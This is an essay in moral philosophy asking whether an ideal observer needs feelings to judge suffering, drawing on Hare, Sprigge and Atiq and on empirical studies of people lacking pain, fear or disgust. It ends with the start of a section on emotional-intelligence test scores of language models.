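Hare thinks that a moral judgement prescribes the same thing for every similar situation, whoever is in it. Suppose a driver says he ought to move a stranger's bicycle to park his car. He must then accept that someone should do the same to him if he were in the cyclist's position and had the cyclist's preferences. Hare says that once the driver fully knows those preferences, he will "acquire preferences equal to his" about what should happen in that case. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, follows Allan Gibbard in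 calling this principle conditional reflection. Under this principle, if I fully know what I would prefer in a hypothetical case, I must now have a preference about that case with the same direction and strength.

Hare gives no numbers, but suppose the driver wants to move the bicycle with a strength of 5, and the cyclist mildly objects with a strength of 2. Once the driver fully understands the cyclist, he has two preferences about moving the bicycle, one of +5 and one of −2. Hare thinks he should weigh them as he would if the bicycle were his own, and moving it were a small nuisance but being unable to park were a large one. The sum is +3, so he moves the bicycle.

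The verdict changes if the cyclist has a bad leg and would hate having to look for the bicycle. It can also change if a third person objects, such as a shopkeeper whose door the bicycle would block.

| Case | Driver | Cyclist | Shopkeeper | Sum | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The cyclist mildly objects | +5 | −2 | – | +3 | Move it |
| The cyclist has a bad leg | +5 | −7 | – | −2 | Leave it |
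| The shopkeeper objects too | +5 | −2 | −4 | −1 | Leave it |

In the last case, the driver's preference is stronger than either objection but weaker than both together. The method assumes that we can measure different people's preferences on a single scale, which Hare more or less takes for granted.

### From "if I were you" to you

Schueler and Persson found a gap in this argument. The driver's original preference is about the actual street, while his new one is about an imaginary street on which he is the cyclist. Moving the actual bicycle doesn't frustrate the new preference, so the two don't conflict, and it isn't clear why he should add them up.

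Hare answers that a moral judgement must be the same for every position, so the driver has to check whether his preference prevails in all of them. This works for two people. With three, the driver's +5 outweighs the cyclist's −2 in one position and the shopkeeper's −4 in another, so he moves the bicycle even though the three preferences sum to −1.

As a repair, Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg proposed finding one preference, the same in all three positions, that departs as little as possible from the original +5, −2 and −4. If they treat each set of numbers as a point in space and measure the straight-line distance, the closest preference is the average, −⅓, and the driver leaves the bicycle alone. If they add up the sizes of the three changes, the closest is the middle value, −2. The two measures can give opposite verdicts. If the driver's preference had a strength of 9, the average would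 be +1 but the middle value would still be −2. Rabinowicz doesn't claim to know why the straight-line measure should be the right one.

Fully knowing what hunger is like would give an ideal observer, at most, a wish to be fed if it were one of the hungry. Hare gets from this to a wish that the hungry be fed by requiring moral judgements to apply whichever position one is in. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains, he allows that people can escape this requirement by declining to make moral judgements, so understanding alone wouldn't be enough to make someone help.

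Firth's observer may be better placed than the driver. Because it is disinterested, it can't care more about a hungry person just because that person is itself. If it wants to be fed in the imagined case where it is hungry, it should want the same for anyone who is hungry. But Rabinowicz points out that conditional reflection expresses people's ordinary concern for themselves. An observer without that concern might never wish to be fed.

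### Does knowing a preference mean sharing it?

Another, more direct objection to conditional reflection is that people can know what they would want in a situation without now wanting it for that situation. A woman gives a friend her car keys before a party because she knows that after four drinks she will want to drive home, and she now wants to prevent that. Rabinowicz makes the same point about cruelty. He knows that he would want to cause pain if he were a sadist, but this doesn't make him want to cause pain in that case.

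Hare's defence depends on his claim that the word "I" is partly prescriptive. When I call someone "I", he thinks, I express a special concern for satisfying that person's preferences. If somebody asks how I would feel about being put in a maltreated man's place, with his preferences, I will say that if it would be me, I already have the same aversion to it as he does. If I didn't, Hare thinks, I wouldn't really be thinking of the man as me.

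Conditional reflection is the principle that if I fully understand what someone else wants, I must now want the same thing for the case in which I am that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a doubt about this using Napoleon, who very much wanted to win at Waterloo. If I really could be Napoleon, it is strange that logic should dictate what I now want to happen in that case. Rabinowicz suggests that conditional reflection may be a requirement of rationality, with exceptions for preferences that we now regard as corrupt or irrational.

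That weaker principle is plausible for suffering. The woman can disown her later wish to drive because it is foolish, but wanting agony to stop is usually not foolish. Still, an observer might break a requirement of rationality without being ignorant of anything.

Zeno Vendler tried to help Hare by arguing that when the driver imagines being the cyclist, he imagines the same situation from another perspective, not a different one. All the preferences would then be about one situation, so they could conflict. Rabinowicz replies that this creates a worse problem. If the driver is imagining really being someone else, his concern for himself gives him no reason to adopt that person's preferences. Smith's two ways of imagining lead to the same choice. I can imagine myself in your place and care because it is me, or I can imagine being you and need some other reason to care.

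### Sprigge: do we fully believe in other people's pain?

The British philosopher Timothy Sprigge argues in *The Rational Foundations of Ethics* (1988) that anyone who fully acknowledges another person's pain will be swayed by it, without needing another reason. He holds that the idea of something bad is itself unpleasant, and that consciousness has a basic tendency to get rid of what is unpleasant. Usually, though, we see symptoms such as tears and say that the person is suffering, but hardly take in that the suffering is as real as our own. Sprigge explains our indifference to other people's joys and sufferings by saying that "we do not fully believe in them".

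Sprigge (2000) argues in *Is the esse of intrinsic value percipi?* that believing someone is in pain always has some tendency to make us want it to stop, and that this tendency gets stronger as we realise the pain more vividly. He admits that when he is a little hungry, he sometimes thinks more intensely about his next meal than about starving people on television. He quotes the philosopher Josiah Royce, who says that we make a ghost of our neighbour, "as the imprudent man makes of his future self a ghost". The comparison is a good one because a man who keeps putting off the dentist knows that his tooth will hurt later and cares about himself, but the future pain doesn't seem quite real to him.

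Sprigge also argues that the connection between pain and motivation is more than a fact about human psychology. He asks us to imagine a species that feels and anticipates pain but seeks it out, and that avoids pleasure. He thinks we find this absurd. To the objection that it is absurd only because "pain" means whatever a creature avoids, Sprigge replies that after a long time without serious pain, we half forget what it is like. When it returns, we recognise a distinctive quality, and our attempt to stop it is a further fact.

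This is persuasive about our own pain, but less so about other people's. A rower near the end of a race knows how the crew in the next boat feel, because his own legs and lungs are burning too. He pulls harder at that moment because he knows how much it will hurt them to respond. Sprigge could say that the rower has some wish to spare them but a much stronger wish to win. That may be true, but it is hard to test for a tendency that other desires can always hide. And if we count someone's grasp of pain as vivid only when it moves them, Sprigge's claim becomes true by definition. We would need a separate test of vividness, such as how well the rower could describe the other crew's pain.

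The ideal observer has no competing goal, such as winning a race, so even a weak tendency might decide how it reacts. Sprigge says he mostly looks away from suffering, but the observer can't, because Firth requires it to imagine everything. However, an observer without feelings couldn't find the idea of pain unpleasant, so Sprigge's explanation, unlike Hare's argument, excludes an unfeeling observer even if it has desires.

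### Atiq: what would it take to know someone's pain?

In their paper on sharing pain, Atiq and Duncan argued that being aware of a pain moves us to relieve it. In *Knowledge by acquaintance & impartial virtue*, Atiq (2025) builds on this claim to argue that indifference to suffering involves a lack of knowledge by acquaintance, which is direct awareness of a thing. We can state the argument using Anna and Ben, the friends outside the doctor's surgery.

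1. When Ben suffers, he is directly aware of a particular pain and of his own felt aversion to it.
2. To be acquainted with his suffering, Anna would have to be directly aware of that same pain and that same aversion.
3. Nothing about how the aversion feels marks it as Ben's. We can imagine two people with a shared brain who have one headache between them, and each could feel it as their own.
4. So if Anna were acquainted with Ben's suffering, she would feel averse to his pain and have some motivation to end it.

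The closest real case may be Krista and Tatiana, conjoined twins with a band of tissue connecting their brains. After a fall while sledging, Krista said she had felt her sister's pain but that it hadn't hurt her. This sounds like awareness of pain without aversion to it, but the twins' mother said both of them cried. Atiq thinks it more likely that Krista felt a milder pain or that the connection didn't carry all of the feeling, though he isn't sure what to make of the case.

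The argument's conclusion follows largely from how Atiq defines suffering. He counts the aversion as part of the suffering, so anyone directly aware of all of a person's suffering would have the aversion too. This would apply to Zagzebski's God, who is a co-subject of everything we feel, but not directly to Firth's observer, which only has to imagine what people feel.

It doesn't apply to ordinary people either, because Atiq doubts that anyone has ever been acquainted with someone else's pain. So neither the people who rush to help Ben nor those who are unmoved by his suffering have this knowledge. Atiq accepts this, but he thinks kind people do better because the distress they feel when they empathise approximates acquaintance. That distress is unpleasant, as Ben's pain is, and can seem like direct contact with what he is going through.

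Empathic distress doesn't guarantee that Anna will help Ben, since she could escape it by thinking about something else or, in Atiq's example, by taking an anti-empathy pill. Atiq thinks this would show a lack of intellectual courage, like refusing to believe an unwelcome truth. Relieving Ben's pain would instead make her distress easier to bear without shutting out what he feels. But if Anna knows that the distress is only her own, it is less clear what knowledge of Ben she would lose by taking the pill. At most, she might lose some of the fine detail that Atiq and Duncan think fades when a feeling stops.

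Atiq also considers the objection that someone acquainted with Ben's pain would be selfish, because she would only be trying to end a pain she felt herself. He replies that people in pain usually just want *this* pain to stop, without thinking about whose it is. An impartial observer could want that too.

### Learning how bad it is

A man with severe depression may know that his daughter's illness is terrible for her and still feel no urge to do anything. If so, knowing how bad something is doesn't always motivate people, and we should separate the claim that understanding motivates from the claim that feelings teach us how bad suffering is.

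Jefferson (2019), in *The Moral Significance of Empathy*, defends a claim of the second kind. By empathy he means having the same type of feeling as the other person, at about the same intensity. He argues that when we empathize with a suffering person, we learn not only what they feel but also how bad the suffering is for them and how strong one of our reasons to help them is. In his view, we learn only which feeling they have if we find out in other ways. Defenders of empathy usually say that we learn from it what other people feel. Jefferson thinks this isn't enough to answer critics such as Bloom, since we could get the same information by asking people or working it out, without the bias and exhaustion of empathy.

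Suppose a doctor has treated kidney stones for twenty years. She knows that patients describe the pain as terrible, and she gives them morphine quickly. Then she has a kidney stone herself and says she had no idea. She seems to have learned how bad the pain is, and perhaps that she had more reason to hurry than she realised.

A doctor who has felt the pain of a stone herself can infer from a scan how bad her next patient's pain is, without feeling any distress at the time. So inference can give her more than Jefferson allows, provided she has had the feeling before. This is better support for the view that an ideal observer must be capable of feeling than for the view that it must feel something whenever it judges. Knowing how strong a reason the patient's pain gives her to help him also doesn't tell the doctor whom to treat first, because a quiet patient with a burst appendix may need her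 more.

Johnston (2001), in *The Authority of Affect*, makes a broader claim about values, focusing on very specific ones, such as the particular way a song is charming or a corpse is disgusting. He thinks only beings with the right sensibility can grasp these values, much as we need to see cherry red to make many judgements about it. Reasoning can take judgements about these values into account but can't produce them.

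Johnston argues that feelings can reveal something in their objects that makes our desires intelligible to us. He rejects the view, which Hume sometimes took, that we project our feelings onto a world without values. He asks us to imagine someone with a strong urge to turn doorknobs anticlockwise, who doesn't want to open the doors and doesn't enjoy the feel of the knobs. This person might find the urge hard to resist but would have no idea why they were turning the knobs, whereas someone who plays too much chess at least knows what is appealing about it.

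Johnston applies this to harm with the example of a skilled target shooter who winces and misses when he first aims at an animal. He thinks the shooter's revulsion reveals something about injuring a body, and that hunters harden themselves partly by learning not to attend to it.

These examples show that feelings help us make sense of what we want, but not whether feelings detect values or create them. An unfeeling observer is limited either way. If Johnston is right that feelings detect values, the observer can't detect some of them. If Hume is right that feelings create values, there may be no independent values for it to miss, but it still lacks the feelings of approval and disapproval it would need to judge.

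### A judge who enjoys pain

A torturer might enjoy inflicting pain that he has felt himself and remembers exactly, and he might choose his methods with great care. He would seem to understand suffering better than most of us do.

Hare can say that the torturer must have a preference against the torture, as strong as the victim's, for the imaginary case where he is the victim. The torturer could agree and carry on, since he isn't the victim. But if he is willing to make a moral judgement, the archangel's sum applies to him. Suppose his preference for continuing has a strength of 4 and the victim's preference for stopping has a strength of 9. The total is −5, so he should stop. However, the archangel fully understands every sadist too. If six sadists are watching and each has a preference of strength 1 for continuing, the total is +1, and the archangel approves of the torture.

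Sprigge answers that the sadist doesn't see the pain as it really is. He thinks that sadism and masochism come from the same fascination with pain. The sadist imagines the pain as exciting in a way that it isn't for the victim. Sprigge says the pain would not attract the sadist if he imagined it as purely awful, as it is for the victim. More ordinary brutality may come from a weak imagination, or from imagining only the screams.

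This may be true of some sadists, but it doesn't fit our torturer well. He would be disappointed to find out that his victim was secretly enjoying himself, because what excites him is that the experience is awful for the victim. Sprigge can still say that the torturer feels some aversion and that his pleasure outweighs it. In that case, full understanding tends to move people in the right direction but doesn't determine how they react overall. We could trust the reaction of an observer with no competing desires, but not that of one with a general taste for suffering.

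The torturer isn't a counterexample to Atiq's view, because he remembers his own pain but isn't acquainted with his victim's. If he were, he would share the victim's aversion to it. But an observer acquainted with everybody's states would also share the torturer's desire to hurt people. Atiq replies that the urgent needs of others would outweigh such desires, and that people probably have these desires only because they don't know what their victims suffer. The six spectators are a problem for the first reply, and the second depends on the assumption that nobody who really knew the suffering could want it.

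Jefferson can accept that the torturer knows how bad the pain is, which may be why he chose it. It is harder to say whether the torturer also knows that he has a strong reason to stop. He might call the badness a reason to continue, and an observer with the same tastes could too.

For Johnston, the question is which feelings reveal values. He says that when other people are unmoved by something I find beautiful, either I am mistaken or they are blind to its beauty. A sadist could say the same about people who see nothing attractive in agony. Johnston requires the feeling to be appropriate and recognises that a corrupt person might be happily absorbed in running a concentration camp, so we need some way to tell which feelings are appropriate.

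Atiq discusses a proposal by Colin Marshall that might help. Marshall thinks compassion reveals pain because compassion is itself unpleasant and so resembles pain. The sadist's pleasure doesn't resemble what his victim feels. This difference gives us a reason to trust the compassionate person without assuming that compassion is good. It counts against a sadist who feels only pleasure, but a sadist who also faintly felt something like the victim's pain would partly meet Marshall's standard.

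### A judge that works it out

Imagine a being with no feelings that observes that people scream, beg, and give up almost anything to make certain pains stop, and that they don't regret this later. It concludes that pain is bad and that a kidney stone is much worse than a stubbed toe. Knowing this needn't move it at all. People with psychopathy may be a partial real-life comparison, though what they understand is an empirical question.

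Sprigge would say that such a being has the words without much grasp of what they mean. His claim is more convincing here than it was for the torturer. Johnston compares feelings to ordinary perception, and imagines someone who suddenly has detailed convictions about the next room without seeing or hearing anything. That person would need to check how reliable the convictions were before trusting them. The being is better off because it has evidence, but it is a little like a critic who has never tasted wine and ranks bottles by other people's reviews. The ranking might be perfect, but the critic can't find out first-hand what makes one bottle better than another.

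Whether the being is missing anything important depends on what makes pain bad. If pain is bad only because people want it to stop, the being could know exactly how bad it is by measuring how much they want it to stop. If pain is bad because of how it feels, the being can correctly conclude that pain is bad but doesn't know the feeling that makes it bad.

Either way, the being could act well if it also wanted people not to suffer. Johnston compares the people Kant admired for doing the right thing without any feeling for it to an archer without fingers who wins a gold medal. The achievement is impressive, but no archer should cut off their fingers to imitate it. That seems a fair description of the being. Still, the archer hits the target, while the torturer has the feeling the being lacks but aims at something else. A prisoner who had to choose one of them as his judge would be wise to choose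 the being that had only worked out that pain is bad, as long as it wanted people not to suffer.

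## What do people who lack a feeling understand of it in others?

Researchers have tested people who lack a particular feeling or have it only faintly. Some were born unable to feel pain, and others lost much of their fear or disgust to brain damage. Nobody has tested a person like Nora, who had never felt anything.

Their results bear on a dispute about how anyone recognises emotions. According to simulation accounts, we recognise a feeling partly by producing something like it in ourselves. Bastiaansen, Thioux and Keysers (2009), in *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions*, give the example of seeing someone bite into a sandwich and grimace. Our stomach may turn, and we know at once that he isn't enjoying it. The rival view is that we have learned what grimaces usually mean and apply that knowledge, as a doctor can recognise a rash she has never had. Hume's Anna is closer to the doctor,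 because she works out that Ben is afraid before she feels any fear herself.

Much of the evidence for simulation comes from brain scans. In a 2003 experiment that Bastiaansen and colleagues describe, researchers scanned people while they breathed in foul smells and while they watched films of actors sniffing a glass and looking disgusted. Smelling and watching activated an overlapping area in and around the insula, a fold of the cortex that helps to register the state of the body. If recognising an emotion in others depends on the brain areas we use to feel it, people who can't feel that emotion should have trouble recognising it.

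### People who have never felt pain

A few people are born unable to feel physical pain. *Is pain the price of empathy?* (Danziger, Prkachin and Willer, 2006) compared twelve of them with people who feel pain normally. Hard pinching, pinpricks and temperatures of 0 and 50 degrees Celsius caused the patients no discomfort anywhere on their bodies.

The patients did well on two of the three main tests. They rated the pain of situations described in words, such as a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller, much as other people did. They were also about as likely as other people to see pain in a face. The third test used video clips of accidents, including a gymnast falling from a bar and a skateboarder landing on his back (The Neurocritic, *Misery and Empathy*, 2006). The clips didn't show the victims' faces or include their cries. The patients rated the pain of these accidents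 lower than the other participants did, disagreed more among themselves, and found the clips less upsetting.

One explanation is that the patients had learned about pain from what people say and how they look when they are in pain. Most people have heard complaints about the dentist, but few have heard how much it hurts to fall off a gymnastics bar. Someone who has felt pain can fill that gap by remembering a smaller fall. If this is right, the patients lacked information that an ideal observer would have, such as exactly what each fall did to the gymnast's nerves and what she said afterwards.

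The good results also have to be interpreted carefully, because a patient can rate the drilled tooth nine out of ten just from hearing people say it is terrible. His rating then shows that he knows how bad others find it, but not that he knows what it is like.

Patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about sharing other people's emotions also gave higher pain ratings, for both the faces and the accidents. The researchers found no such link among the people who could feel pain. With only twelve patients, this result could be partly chance, but it suggests that the patients had to use a general responsiveness to others, while most people can rely on their own experience of pain.

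In 2009, Danziger, Faillenot and Peyron scanned the brains of thirteen such patients and thirteen other people as they looked at pictures of painful situations and faces in pain, and imagined how the person felt. *The Neurobiology of Empathy through Pain Research* (ShockMD, 2009) explains that the researchers expected the patients to show less activity in the front part of the insula and in part of the cingulate cortex. Both areas respond when people are in pain or see others in pain. But the patients' responses in these areas were similar to those of the other participants.

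The groups differed in areas along the middle of the brain that seem to help people take another's emotional perspective. Patients with higher empathy scores showed more activity there, but in the other participants, empathy scores and activity were barely related. In Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*, Danziger describes the patients' empathy as "far from automatic". They may be relating the physical pain they see to emotional pain they have felt.

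The scans don't show that the patients were sharing the pain in the pictures. Health Imaging reports an experiment in which Tim Salomons and colleagues applied painful stimuli to the hands of two people who can't feel pain and four who can. The first two felt no pain, but the brain areas that usually respond to pain responded normally. Activity in these areas therefore doesn't show that someone is in pain, let alone that they are sharing someone else's. This also weakens the argument that overlapping brain activity is evidence of simulation.

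### Dulling the pain of people who can feel it

A better way to test whether empathy depends on one's own pain is to change the pain and see whether empathy changes too. In *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015) gave about half of 102 participants an inactive pill and convinced them it was a powerful painkiller, a belief that often reduces pain. All the participants then received electric shocks and watched another person receive them. The researchers told them that the pill did not affect the other person's pain.

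The people who had taken the pill felt less pain. They also thought the other person was in less pain, and found watching them less unpleasant. In a second experiment, the researchers gave fifty new participants the fake painkiller and gave half of them naltrexone as well, which blocks the body's own opioids. Those who took naltrexone felt more pain and more empathy than those who didn't.

These participants had been in pain many times before, and the pill presumably didn't erase their memories of it. If it really did reduce their empathy, remembering a feeling may not be a full substitute for being able to have it now. The retired sailor, who relies on his memory of seasickness, might then understand it in others less well than someone who can still get seasick.

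But later experiments from the same Vienna laboratory gave weaker results. In *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain* (2022), Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues repeated the placebo procedure with 90 people. In *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain* (2026), Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm gave 35 people naltrexone in one session and a dummy pill in another, without telling them what either was. The researchers expected naltrexone to increase pain, but people rated the shocks as less painful after taking it. The table gives the size of each effect in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

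| Experiment | Own pain | Rating of the other person's pain | Own distress at seeing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rütgen and colleagues: placebo | Lower (0.79) | Lower (0.52) | Lower (0.44) |
| Rütgen and colleagues: naltrexone added to placebo | Higher (0.62) | Higher (0.70) | Higher (0.63) |
| Hartmann and colleagues: placebo | Lower | No clear change (0.15 or less) | No clear change (0.15 or less) |
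| Braunstein and colleagues: naltrexone alone | Lower (0.43) | No clear change (0.21) | Lower (0.36) |

People's distress at another's pain rose or fell with their own pain in three of the four experiments, including the one in which the drug had the opposite of the expected effect. Their judgement of how much pain the other person felt followed their own pain in only two. So the evidence that our own pain affects how upset we get at another's pain is somewhat better than the evidence that it affects what we know about that pain, but neither is strong.

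Hartmann and colleagues also let participants squeeze a handgrip to prevent some of the six shocks the other person was due to receive. People who had taken the placebo were less willing to squeeze when it would prevent only one shock, but they helped as much as everyone else when it would prevent more. An observer whose own pain was dulled might therefore still react properly to serious suffering.

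Braunstein and colleagues note that no other laboratory has yet replicated the Vienna placebo studies. The closest thing to an outside test may be a Beijing study, *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2020). In it, a placebo reduced activity in the back part of the insula when participants saw pictures of people in pain. However, the researchers scanned only people who had already responded to the placebo in an earlier test.

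### Losing fear and losing disgust

The best-known person with very little fear is a woman called SM. A rare disease destroyed her amygdalae, two structures deep in the brain. In the 1990s, Ralph Adolphs and colleagues found that she was poor at recognising fear in faces. She could draw a happy or angry face from memory, but she said she didn't know what a frightened face would look like. In 2011, Justin Feinstein and colleagues reported taking her to a pet shop with snakes and to a haunted house. She was curious about the snakes and laughed at the monsters.

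SM, who couldn't feel fear, recognised it in others as well as anyone when she was told to look at their eyes. *A mechanism for impaired fear recognition after amygdala damage* (Adolphs and colleagues, 2005) reports that she didn't look at people's eyes spontaneously, whatever their expression. This mostly affected her recognition of fear because wide eyes are its clearest sign. Her difficulty had seemed to fit simulation accounts, which would predict that she couldn't recognise fear because she couldn't feel it.

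The instruction gave SM information she had been missing, and this was enough, though it could hardly have given her the ability to feel fear. Her problem seems to have been attention. *Impaired fixation to eyes following amygdala damage arises from abnormal bottom-up attention* (2011) supports this, since she avoided the eyes most when she first looked at a face. Most of us look there without deciding to. Perhaps being able to feel fear, or having the brain structures that make it possible, helps us notice what matters. An ideal observer wouldn't need that help, because it attends to everything.

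SM could also recognise fear in voices without obvious difficulty, though some other patients with similar damage can't. Patients who have trouble recognising frightened faces can still describe situations that would frighten people. They know roughly what fear is for and when people feel it, which is the kind of knowledge Goldie's Irene had before she went out on the ice.

Disgust fits simulation accounts better. *Man's brain incurs disgusting loss*, by Bower, describes how Andrew Calder and colleagues compared NK, a 25-year-old man, with twenty people without brain damage. A stroke had damaged NK's insula and the putamen, a nearby structure. He recognised most emotions in faces but often failed to recognise disgust. He also had trouble with the sound of retching, so looking at the wrong part of the face can't fully explain his problem. His own disgust was much milder than other people's,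 even at the thought of eating chocolate shaped like faeces. But he knew that a picture of a filthy toilet would disgust others.

NK's case fits the idea that we use our own disgust to recognise disgust quickly in a face or a sound, but it doesn't prove it, because the stroke might have damaged two separate abilities that depend on neighbouring tissue. His answer about the toilet also shows he had another way to reach the right conclusion.

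Holtmann, Bruchmann and colleagues (2020), in *Lateralized Deficits of Disgust Processing After Insula-Basal Ganglia Damage*, looked for the same pattern by comparing eight men with damage to this region, four on the left side of the brain and four on the right, with nineteen healthy men. Earlier cases had conflicted; one man with similar damage on the right side, for example, had no trouble with disgust. Holtmann and colleagues combined several tests into one disgust score, which was lower than normal after damage on the left but higher than normal after damage on the right.

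This may explain why the earlier cases conflicted, but it provides little support for simulation, because the combined score mixed recognising disgust with feeling it. Neither group of patients clearly differed from the healthy men on any individual disgust test except questionnaires about their own feelings. So patients with damage on the left could have felt less disgust and still recognised it normally in other people.

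### Having a feeling without making use of it

People with alexithymia have feelings but find it hard to identify and describe them. A man with alexithymia may notice that his chest is tight and his hands are cold but not know whether he is anxious, angry or ill. In 2010, Geoffrey Bird and colleagues scanned autistic and non-autistic adults while another person received painful shocks. In both groups, those with more alexithymia had weaker responses in the left front part of the insula. Autism made no difference once the researchers took alexithymia into account. In 2013, Richard Cook and colleagues found that alexithymia, not autism, predicted poor recognition of facial expressions.

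So having emotions may not help someone much in understanding other people's feelings unless they can also tell their own apart, as NK could tell his anger from his fear. An observer who had a full range of emotions but couldn't tell which was which might do worse than the twelve patients who had never felt pain.

People with psychopathy feel physical pain and pleasure, and can get very angry, but many studies have found that they feel little fear. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* compares them with people who have damaged amygdalae, since both groups tend to have trouble feeling fear and recognising it in others. People with psychopathy may have trouble recognising fear partly because they pay less attention to the eyes. *Psychopathic traits are associated with reduced attention to the eyes* compares them with SM, a patient with amygdala damage, and in 2006 Mark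 Dadds and colleagues found that boys with psychopathic traits recognised fear better when told to look at the eyes.

In a 2013 study, Harma Meffert and colleagues tested whether people with psychopathy can't share others' feelings or just don't. They scanned the brains of 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 other men watching films of one hand touching another in an affectionate, painful or rejecting way. They touched the participants' own hands in similar ways to find which brain areas responded to the experience itself. When the men simply watched the films, these areas responded less in the offenders. When the researchers asked everyone to try to feel what the people in the films felt, the difference was much smaller.

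This suggests that the offenders had an ability they didn't normally use. But the same year, Jean Decety and colleagues found less encouraging results in 121 male prisoners, 37 of whom scored high for psychopathy. The prisoners looked at pictures of injuries and imagined them happening either to themselves or to someone else. The men with high scores showed a typical response in brain areas linked to pain when they imagined being hurt themselves, but their response was abnormal when they imagined someone else being hurt.

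These two ways of imagining are close to the ones Smith didn't distinguish. The prisoners could imagine themselves in the injured person's place, but this didn't carry over to imagining the other person being hurt. The two studies used different pictures and instructions, so they may not conflict, and an instruction to "feel with" someone doesn't specify whether to imagine oneself or the other person being hurt. Either way, we can't tell from brain activity whether a prisoner cared.

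Firth's observer can't ignore anybody, so it matters for his theory whether people can't imagine a feeling or just don't bother to. Neither brain study answers Henson's question of whether such an observer would disapprove of hurting people if it had the psychology of Meffert's offenders.

### What blind people know about colour

The patients who can't feel pain had clearly learned a lot about it from other people. Studies of people born blind give a better idea of how far such learning can go. The philosopher John Locke thought that blind people could learn facts about colour but would not understand them.

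In 2021, Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues compared what blind and sighted adults know about colour. The blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs are red, but they were just as good at reasoning about why things have the colours they do. Both groups thought that two bananas are more likely than two cars to be the same colour, since a banana's colour comes from the kind of thing it is, while people paint cars as they like. They also thought that two stop signs would match, because the colour serves a purpose. Both groups made the same sorts of inferences about objects that the researchers had invented, so the blind participants weren't just repeating things they had heard.

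This result is stronger evidence than the pain patients' questionnaire answers that people can understand something they have never experienced. Locke was wrong if he thought blind people could only memorise facts about colour. The result also supports Blaiklock's view that someone who has never grieved can tell when grief is appropriate. Such a person could probably work out, for example, why people grieve for a house they grew up in but rarely for a hotel.

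But none of the questions were about what yellow looks like. The blind participants had learned the causes and uses of colour, much as Nora knew what causes grief without knowing how it feels.

### Is it enough to have been there?

Experience may not be the best guide to other people's feelings, because people who have been through something can be less compassionate toward others who struggle with it. In one 2015 study by Rachel Ruttan, Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Loran Nordgren, people taking part in a charity jump into the icy water of Lake Michigan read about a man called Pat, who had planned to jump but lost his nerve. Some read about him before their own jump and others a week after it. Those who had already jumped had less compassion for Pat and more contempt.

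The researchers found the same pattern with more serious hardships. People who had got through unemployment were harsher than others towards an unemployed man who started selling drugs. People who had been bullied had more compassion than others for a bullied teenager who was coping, but less for one who had lashed out violently. Most people expect the opposite. When the researchers asked 112 people which of two teachers would have more compassion for the violent teenager, 99 chose the one who had been bullied.

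Ruttan and colleagues think that people who have overcome a hardship forget how bad it was but remember that they managed. An earlier experiment, by Nordgren and others in 2011, shows how quickly such forgetting can happen. The researchers asked participants whether exposing prisoners to cold was acceptable. Those who had an arm in ice water while answering judged the practice more harshly than those who didn't. Participants who had taken their arm out ten minutes earlier judged it much like those who had never put an arm in.

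This fits Atiq and Duncan's claim that the detail of a feeling fades soon after it stops. It is also the best evidence here that a judge needs to feel something while judging, at least if the judge has a human memory. But the people with an arm in ice water aren't necessarily right, because pain might make someone exaggerate how bad another person's pain is. One of Nordgren's experiments, however, suggested that the comfortable people were mistaken.

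A similar experience can also make people less accurate about what someone else feels. For example, a woman whose own divorce left her furious may see fury in a friend who is mostly relieved. In four studies published in 2020, Jacob Israelashvili and colleagues showed 803 people videos of others describing painful events in their lives, and compared the viewers' judgements with the speakers' own reports. Viewers who had been through something similar were worse at identifying the speaker's emotions, partly because the video upset them more.

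Trying to take the other person's perspective doesn't seem to solve this. In 2018, Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley published 25 experiments on whether it makes people more accurate. They asked participants to read emotions from faces and postures, tell real smiles from fake ones, detect lies, and predict what their spouses would like. Taking the other's perspective made participants less self-centred but no more accurate, and if anything slightly less accurate, though most people had thought it would help. Talking to the other person first did help.

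These experiments are a problem for anyone who thinks imagination gives us knowledge of other people's minds. They are less of a problem for Firth. The participants had to guess what other people felt, but his observer already knows this and needs imagination only to make that knowledge vivid.

### What all these people could draw on

Everyone in these studies had feelings to reason from. The patients who had never felt physical pain had felt sad and lonely, and Danziger suggested that they may have used those feelings to understand another person's injury. NK had 25 years of ordinary disgust before his stroke. SM remembered being terrified of a dog as a child, and in 2013 Feinstein and colleagues found that she panicked when she breathed air high in carbon dioxide. Even the blind participants had four other senses, so they knew what it is for one thing to sound different from another.

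They are therefore more like Irene, who lacked one emotion, than like Nora. For most of them the gap was also much wider than Hume's missing shade of blue, and they still did well when somebody told them what was happening or they could see a face. This doesn't show that Nora would do nearly as well, because the pain patients' judgements depended on how readily they shared other people's emotions, and Nora had no emotions to share. A person who lacks only one feeling may lose little understanding of others because the remaining feelings make up for it, but nobody has been able to study a person who has no feelings at all.

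## How well do artificial systems model human feelings?

Researchers have tested many artificial systems that may have no feelings. Most of these tests use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people, and then to answer as a helpful assistant. The model is a little like Nora before her operation, because it starts from what people have written about grief.

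Researchers have measured four ways a model might handle human feelings, and a model that does well on one often does badly on another. Suppose a man forgets a friend's birthday, and she texts him, "No worries, I know you've been busy." A model might pick "hurt" from a list as the emotion people usually feel in this situation. It might predict what this particular woman feels, which could be relief if she hates birthdays. It might write her a reply that she finds kind. Or it might have an internal state that works the way hurt does in people and affects what the model does next.

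### Naming the right emotion

Psychologists test emotional intelligence with multiple-choice questions about short stories. In one story, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker must choose whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The expected answer is relief.

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five emotional intelligence tests to six models in December 2024 and January 2025. ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3 scored 84 per cent, Copilot 365 82, ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku 79, and Gemini 1.5 Flash 76. People who took the tests in the original validation studies averaged 56 per cent.

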